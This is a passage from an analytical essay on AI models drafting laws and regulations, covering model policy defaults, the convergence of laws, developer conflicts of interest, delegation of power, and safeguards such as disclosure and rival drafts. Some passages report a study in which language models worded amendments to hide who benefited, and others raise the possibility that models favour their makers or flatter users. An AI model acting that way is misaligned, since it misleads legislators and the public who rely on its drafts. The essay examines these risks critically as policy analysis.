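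The wording of the prompts probably explains much of that support, since one of the supposedly neutral prompts is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. But a request for legislation also implies that legislation is the right approach. If a councillor asks for a snow ordinance, a model is unlikely to respond with a memo arguing that the city should clear the snow itself.

The models' political differences depended on the issue. For example, Grok gave much more support than the others to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. A language model classified all the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications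 against human judgements.

Many choices in a law also have no clear place on a left–right scale. Knowing that a model leans left might help predict whether its rent law favours tenants, but not whether its snow ordinance requires clearing within 24 hours or by 9 a.m.

### When many governments use the same model

Nay warned in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) that AI could gradually push policy towards outcomes that look like what citizens want but aren't, even if no AI system had a goal of its own. He was writing about lobbying, where companies save money by checking less of what AI writes. Language models that share defaults could have a similar effect when they draft laws, and would also make those laws more alike.

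Suppose that, without AI, 40 per cent of cities would give owners 24 hours to clear snow, 30 per cent would give them 12 hours, 20 per cent 48 hours and 10 per cent 6 hours. The chance that two randomly chosen cities have the same deadline is the sum of the squared shares:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

If half of all cities accepted one model's default of 24 hours, regardless of what they would have chosen themselves, the share of cities with that deadline would rise to 70 per cent and the chance of a match to about 0.53. If those cities instead split evenly between a model that defaults to 24 hours and one that defaults to 12, the chance would be about 0.38. Competition between models therefore prevents much of the convergence, as long as their defaults differ.

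Models from different companies take similar political positions, though they could still differ on deadlines and fines. Barmettler found that leading models agreed with one another on the Swiss questionnaire 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for politicians in the same party. In the Swedish study, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the 107 proposals, while Grok and ChatGPT's model stood further apart. Petitions on Change.org became more alike after the site introduced an AI writing tool, but no study seems to have shown that AI has made laws more alike.

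Some uniformity would be welcome. A company with shops in ten cities would rather follow one snow rule than ten, and the Uniform Law Commission seeks this kind of benefit. But the commission debates its texts first, while a model's default can spread without anyone considering whether it is a good rule. Uniformity also leaves fewer cities with different rules to compare, so if 24 hours is too long, it will be harder to find out.

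Explicit instructions can override a default. When Bruinsma and colleagues told models to support a proposal, the models complied in 83 to 93 per cent of cases, rising to 97 to 99 per cent when told to oppose it. A councillor who asks for a 12-hour deadline will almost certainly get one. The weak results for personas in DOCKETBench suggest that broad instructions, such as "be fair to tenants", are less reliable. Instructions also only help with choices the councillor has thought of, and the councillor may not have thought about the burden of proof.

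### When AI products draft rules for AI companies

AI companies have an unusual conflict of interest because legislators may use their products to write the laws that regulate them. This has already happened on a small scale in Massachusetts, where Barry Finegold's staff used ChatGPT to draft a bill and had to prompt it to cover risk assessments. A model that favoured its maker might leave out such a requirement, but so might any model given a short request.

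There seems to be no published evidence that models write weaker rules for AI companies than for other businesses, but they might, whether or not their developers intend it. Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, found that language models could word amendments to make it harder to identify who benefited. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and the finding does not show what they would write for an ordinary user.

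Developers' tests of political bias wouldn't reveal whether a model drafts laws that are lenient with AI companies, because the tests compare the left with the right, and such laws could appeal to either. A better test would be to ask the model for a law on harm caused by AI systems and a matching law on harm caused by medicines. If it caps damages at $1 million for AI developers and $10 million for drug companies, researchers should ask why. There could be a good reason, such as a difference in existing law, so they would need to try many industries.

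Asking several companies' models to draft the same law would help identify some clauses that favor certain AI companies over others. For instance, a rule that exempts models with publicly available weights would benefit the companies that release them, and a rival's model might leave it out. Comparing drafts is a weaker safeguard where all AI companies want the same thing. Every developer would gain from a low cap on damages, so their models could all include one and make it look like standard practice.

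Legislators can also state the important choices themselves, including who is liable and who has to prove what. AI laws attract lobbyists, campaigners and journalists, who would probably notice a low cap on damages but might overlook a narrow definition. If a draft defines "developer" as a company that trains a model from scratch, it leaves out every company that adapts somebody else's model, and a legislator would need to know how the industry works to see the gap.

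## Is drafting by AI a delegation of power, and which rules would limit it?

Someone who thinks that officials delegate power when they adopt AI drafts could argue as follows:

1. A draft contains substantive choices that the person who asked for it did not make.
2. Deciders adopt many of those choices without examining them.
3. If a decider adopts a choice without examining it, the drafter has made that choice.
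4. Whoever makes choices that bind the public has power over the public.
5. Nobody has authorised AI systems to have such power.

If all five premises were true, AI drafting would transfer power to AI systems without authorisation. The conclusion depends on every one of them, and each faces a serious objection.

### Technical help and unexamined choices

One objection to the first premise is that drafting is mostly technical work. Bresciani and Palmirani (2024), in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, compare AI drafting to the help legislators already get from parliamentary civil servants, who are supposed to be politically neutral. They think such help hardly affects legislators' discretion.

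A senator who has settled every point in a bill and asks a model only to find broken cross-references delegates no decisions to it. But the choice between an ordinary tax credit and a grant also looks technical, and it determines whether a family that owes no tax gets any help with a heat pump. AI drafting is most clearly a delegation of power when the request is short, like Rosário's, and less clearly so as the instructions get fuller.

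Legislators may also leave a choice unexamined because they expect someone else to examine it. A member who votes for a 200-page bill can reasonably assume that the other party's staff would have complained about a terrible clause. Relying on others in this way works well for clauses that an organised group cares about, and less well for the rest. In Porto Alegre the council's chief lawyer left the merits to the councillors, who may have assumed that a bill with legal clearance was in good order. Some inattention is harmless, since few people would mind whether a water department has 30 days or 35 to replace a meter. So deciders probably do leave many choices unexamined, but counting those choices would overstate how much control they lose.

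### Adoption by vote

Lawyers would probably object most to the third premise. On the usual legal view, a councillor who votes for a text adopts every word of it, even if she didn't follow the debate.

Bresciani and Palmirani count AI as making a decision only if a constitutional or parliamentary rule authorises it to make binding decisions without human intervention. They treat any other use as assistance, however heavily legislators rely on it. By this test, ChatGPT assisted Porto Alegre's council, because the councillors voted on the result.

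They anticipate the objection that people accept machines' output so readily that the distinction means little. They answer that some uses, such as finding typos, are obviously only assistance, and that education can correct the habit of trusting machines. They add that a legislator who relies completely on AI has made a political choice, provided she remains legally free to choose otherwise. This freedom is part of the free mandate, the principle that neither parties nor voters can legally bind a representative's vote.

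The point about political choice is right about who should answer for a law. Voters in Porto Alegre can blame their councillors for the 30-day deadline, and the councillors can't excuse themselves by blaming ChatGPT. But the point doesn't explain why the deadline is 30 days. If the councillors would have adopted a 60-day deadline had the draft contained one, the draft determined the deadline, even though the councillors are fully responsible for it. The point about education is doubtful, because warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions, although warnings have worked in other tasks.

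Adopting a draft counts for less in a US agency than in a legislature, because the agency must also give reasons, whereas a legislature can usually pass a law without giving any. Ascher and Lewis quote a federal appeals court's view that responsibility for a policy decision must stay with the agency "rather than the computer".

Bresciani and Palmirani worry more about AI that does things no person could, such as finding patterns in enormous amounts of data. Other experts can publicly dispute a human expert's opinion, but legislators may only be able to accept or reject what such a system produces, as people do with a religious truth. Oregon's voters were in a similar position with their school budgets. If a model wrote a tax code too intricate for anyone to amend safely, legislators would face a take-it-or-leave-it vote, which is when an agenda setter has the most influence.

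### A tool without aims

It seems odd to say that a tool has power. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, calls AI a tool that needs "a skilled artisan". *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* compares a language model to a calculator and concludes that the model is not an author. It adds, however, that a model returns plausible text where a calculator returns the correct number.

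That qualification matters a great deal for drafting. A model that writes a snow ordinance has to fill in a deadline for which several figures are possible, whereas 7 times 8 on a calculator has only one answer.

AI drafting can reduce legislators' control over a law without giving anyone else control over it. If a council rolled dice to set a deadline, the dice would have no power over anybody, but the council would still have given up the choice. The objection therefore shows only that "transfer" is the wrong word.

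Drafting by AI delegates power when a person or company with its own aims has shaped the model's output. DOGE gained influence over HUD's regulations by writing SweetREX's prompts, and a software vendor could gain similar influence over a city through a hidden system prompt. Bresciani and Palmirani warn that laws written entirely by AI could shift legislative power to its developers. They see this as a threat to parliamentary autonomy, the principle that a parliament runs its own affairs without outside control. They argue that parliaments should help decide how the AI they use is built and modified, or at least oversee those decisions. The US Congress might be able to do this, but a town council that subscribes to a chatbot could not.

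### Other drafters whom nobody elected

Legal experts pointed out in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) that staff and lobbyists, who are also unelected, already write many bills. Bresciani and Palmirani add that no constitutional democracy bans experts from its parliament, though legislators often can't follow an expert's reasoning.

Most constitutions limit delegation. Under the non-delegation principle, a parliament may not hand its legislative function to another body. This is because laws get their legitimacy from an open process that includes minorities, and because power should not become too concentrated. Bresciani and Palmirani apply this principle to laws that adjust themselves, such as a speed limit that software changes with the traffic. They think a parliament that gives the software vague criteria may have transferred its power in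 substance.

A vague prompt also lets software set a rule. Unlike each new speed limit, however, an AI-drafted bill needs legislators' votes. That is a good reason to treat drafting more leniently, but a weaker one when legislators vote without reading the bill.

AI drafts might also be better than human ones. Cary Coglianese told NPR that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) mention a four-word drafting error in the Affordable Care Act that put more than 7 million Americans' health coverage at risk in 2015. They suggest that AI could catch inconsistencies in long bills, such as one clause omitting a disaster that the other clauses list.

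Coglianese also warned that legislators who rely on AI too much might stop thinking problems through and "start to abdicate". Ryan Calo worried that they might never learn to write laws. A law could therefore have fewer errors and still reflect less of its sponsors' thinking. Lobbyists already draft bills without authorisation, but many people object to that too, so the comparison is hardly a defence of AI drafting. The public may also feel differently about machines than about lobbyists. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash after he cited Google's Gemini to support his position on who may attend Cabinet meetings.

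Even if these objections are right, adopting an AI draft can leave legislators with less control over a law than their votes suggest, and it sometimes gives control to whoever wrote the model's instructions.

### More detailed laws and less discretion for agencies

AI drafting might reduce how much legislatures delegate to agencies. Legislatures leave many details to agencies partly because they lack the staff to write them. Sanders and Schneier argue that AI could write these details and so shift power from the executive to the legislature.

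They expect Congress to want this. They cite research finding that major laws passed between 1993 and 2014 were 65 per cent more complex under divided government, when Congress has more reason to limit the president's discretion. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Details that Congress used to leave out now need a clearer basis in the law.

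Whether Congress would gain power by drafting with AI depends on how much of the detail its members check. Suppose a law on truck brakes involves 200 choices, and Congress now makes 20 of them and leaves 180 to the Department of Transportation. With AI, the bill could cover all 200. If members specify 20 in their instructions and check another 40, the department loses 180 choices but Congress gains only 40, because the model's defaults determine the other 140.

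The department would have had to publish those 140 choices, answer comments on them and defend them in court. Congress has none of these duties, so the public could end up with less protection than before.

PSA Parliaments, a British academic group, reports that the Westminster Foundation for Democracy and the POPVOX Foundation are concerned that executives often adopt AI early while legislatures fall behind, which reinforces executive dominance. SweetREX and the Emirates' Regulatory Intelligence Office fit that description.

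### Maggy Krell's constitutional amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in California's State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. It would go into Article IV of the state constitution, which covers the legislature, and would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decisions. Two-thirds of each house and then the voters would have to approve it. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research and for comparing and summarising laws. Neither the amendment's text nor a measure number seems to have been public just before the planned date.

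The amendment would ban the delegation itself, but Krell did not explain how anyone would tell that it had happened. Calo said such a rule needs to be precise about who can't use what.

If courts adopted Bresciani and Palmirani's formal test, no California law would fail, because the state's legislators vote on every bill. If courts instead looked at AI's actual influence, they would have to find out which clauses legislators had thought about. For example, if a landlords' association sued to void a rent cap because an aide had used ChatGPT to write the definition of "tenant", the court would need the aide's prompts and some idea of what 120 legislators had considered. Legislators would have a good reason to delete their prompts, and tenants could lose the cap because of the aide's shortcut, even though the same definition would be safe if a lobbyist had written it.

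A ban on delegating decisions to AI is easier to apply when one person makes the decision. As it stood in January 2026, California's SB 574 would have barred arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026). An arbitrator usually decides alone, so a court would have only one person's conduct to examine.

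Krell chose a constitutional amendment because it has to go before voters. Bresciani and Palmirani give another reason to avoid ordinary legislation, that parliaments govern their own procedures. But they think a parliament's internal rules would also work. These rules could require particular steps before a vote, so that courts wouldn't have to work out afterward who had really decided.

### Disclosing the use of AI

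Disclosure is meant to leave fewer choices unexamined, since readers who know that AI wrote a draft might check it more closely. Politicians and parliaments seem to have much AI use to disclose. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reports on a study of undisclosed use. *Implementing AI in parliaments*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a global association of parliaments, cites preliminary IPU data showing that 88 per cent of parliaments use AI.

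Under the CRAFT principles, officials should state where and how they used a model, giving more detail as its role moves from language to substance. The paper itself discloses that a model wrote the first draft of the summary table. This is much more useful than "Written with the help of AI" because it tells readers where the model's choices might be.

But the person disclosing a change has to notice that it is substantive. An aide who asks a model to tidy up a definition of "state" may report a change of wording without realising that the new definition excludes tribal nations.

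A broad rule can also fail by covering too many documents. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* discusses problems of definition in a bill that would require an affidavit with any court paper drafted "with the assistance of" generative AI, certifying that a person had checked the paper. If one suggested phrase counts as assistance, nearly every document will need the affidavit, and readers will learn little about which ones to check. According to California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), California's legislators sent the governor a disclosure rule for lawyers, a later version of SB 574, in August 2026.

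Some people will not disclose their use of AI at all, because an aide who broke a rule by using a chatbot is unlikely to report it on a form. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, describes concern about this "shadow AI", the unsanctioned tools that members and staff use.

Sanders and Schneier doubt that disclosure would have changed the result of the vote in Porto Alegre, while Rosário thought it would have prevented the vote. Neither outcome would have helped much with the 30-day deadline, because councillors who rejected the ordinance for being written by a chatbot would have examined the deadline no more closely than those who passed it.

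### Publishing prompts and first drafts

Prompts and first drafts can show what an official asked for and what the model added. California's SB 524 already requires police to keep the first drafts of AI-assisted reports.

For regulations, Ascher proposes in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the public ask for this material when commenting on a proposed rule. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, made such a request about a proposed rule on the federal workforce. It asked which AI product the agency had used, what prompts staff had written, what the product had produced, and how staff had used and checked the output. It also asked whether anyone outside the agency had taken part, which matters because a lobbyist could write the prompt and give an official the output. Ascher concedes that the law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but thinks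 they probably have to give a reasoned response to such a request.

Reviewers inside an office could see the prompts even if the public can't. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends this because models tend to produce answers that users will like. If an official asks for the strongest case for repealing a rule, the model will write one, and a reviewer who sees only the answer may mistake it for a balanced analysis. Internal review also avoids most of the confidentiality dispute that HUD raised.

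Published prompts can mislead. An aide could work out a bill over 200 messages, paste the result into a new conversation with a tidy request, and publish only that last conversation. The vendor's system prompt would probably be missing too. It is also hard to decide when to publish. Porto Alegre's prompt became public after the vote, too late to help the councillors, but a prompt published earlier might reveal that a member would settle for a lower fine.

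### Deciding the policy before drafting

Legislators can leave fewer choices to the drafter by writing down the policy before anyone drafts the text, as Ward Hussey did with tax bills. In the food truck example, the mayor's instruction fixed 3 of 20 choices and the mayor checked 7 others, which left 10 to the drafter. If the mayor had first written a page that fixed 9 choices, and still checked 7 others, the drafter would have settled 4. The mayor could also tell the model to leave a blank wherever the text requires a decision that isn't on the page.

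This rule addresses Coglianese's worry about abdication better than disclosure does, because it requires somebody to think about the policy first. It can still fail if the aide asks a chatbot to write the page. A mayor may also not know which questions to answer. A model could list them, which would give it some influence over the agenda, but a mayor can check and expand a list of questions much more easily than six pages of finished clauses.

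Politicians may resist for a different reason. Sanders and Schneier note that Congress often has strong incentives to be vague and let someone else make the hard decisions. Two factions might both vote for a "reasonable" permit fee but never agree on $200. Making them set the amount in advance could keep the bill from passing.

### Comparing drafts from different models

Rival drafts help with choices that nobody thought to settle in advance. Take the 17 choices that the mayor's original instruction left open. Assume that each has two plausible answers and that each model independently gives the more common one 80 per cent of the time. The chance that two drafts differ on a particular choice is

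2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

so comparing them should reveal about 5 of the 17. With five drafts, the chance that at least one differs from the others is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.67,

which would reveal about 11. The mayor needn't read five ordinances, because software can list the differences.

Real models share much of their training text, so comparing them will probably reveal fewer choices than this. *Some First Principles* also suggests asking one model the same question several times, or with slightly different instructions. That takes less work but will probably reveal even fewer choices.

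The opposition has much more reason than a bill's sponsor to commission a rival draft. Bresciani and Palmirani argue that parliaments must give minority parties fair access to AI tools, because a party that spends more on them could otherwise gain influence that voters did not give it. They suggest fixing each party's share in advance when the tools are scarce, perhaps by party size, as parliaments do with debating time.

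### Making a named person responsible

Much of the guidance for parliaments is general. The guidelines from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2024), written by more than 20 scholars and practitioners, cover topics from ethics to staff training. Guidance from the IPU starts from the principle that AI should support human decision-making, not replace it. Few people would dispute that principle, but it leaves open the same question as Krell's amendment.

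The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, based on a survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries, recommends a policy on what AI may do, human review of its output, and records of how people use it (Rey 2026, *Governance, Data, Technology*). But it gives these duties mostly to staff, and says that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". By contrast, Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, told members in November 2026 that AI could help draft amendments but that they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

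The CRAFT principles would make a specific person answerable for each decision to which a model contributed. This makes it harder to blame the model, but the person may still sign without reading. A stricter version would require reviewers to justify, in a sentence, each unrequested provision they leave in the draft, whereas SweetREX's reviewers had to justify disagreeing with the AI. Reviewers could still have a chatbot write the justifications.

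Two of the paper's other duties are also concrete. Officials should work out whom the model has probably under-represented and get information about them from other sources, which for a snow ordinance might mean phoning some postal workers. They should also keep the ability to work without the model. Bresciani and Palmirani want this too, so that a parliament can carry on during a technical failure. Keeping that ability would also help officials review drafts, because someone who has never written a law will struggle to see what is wrong with one.

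### Limiting the amount of text

All of these checks take time, and AI can produce text faster than anyone can review it. *Some First Principles* recommends that agencies generate no more text than their staff can evaluate, and that senior staff do extra review where a model affects the substance of a rule. Parliaments face the same pressure. The European Parliament is preparing new recommendations on AI in response to a rise in AI-assisted amendments, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*.

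Suppose a legislature has five lawyers who can each spend 30 hours a week on review, and a thorough check of a bill takes 10 hours. They can check 15 bills a week. If members send them 60, each bill gets two and a half hours. A limit of 15 bills a week would make thorough checks possible again, although members might respond by putting four bills' worth of clauses into one. Giving each member a share of the lawyers' hours would avoid this, since a long bill would use up more of that member's share.

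Limits on amendments are harder to justify. Bresciani and Palmirani count drafting and amending laws among the activities that the free mandate protects, and a majority could use a limit to silence its opponents. But they recognise that language models could generate huge numbers of amendments purely to obstruct a bill, and cite the Italian senator Calderoli, who had an automatic amendment generator. They suggest a general ban on abusive uses of AI, which parliaments would have to apply case by case.

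Reviewers' capacity can also be hard to measure. If the five lawyers start using AI to check bills, they may report that they can handle 60 a week, and the legislature may raise the limit to match. Some of the extra capacity would be real, because software can check citations quickly. But the lawyers would have only two and a half hours per bill to consider whether a 30-day deadline is a good idea.
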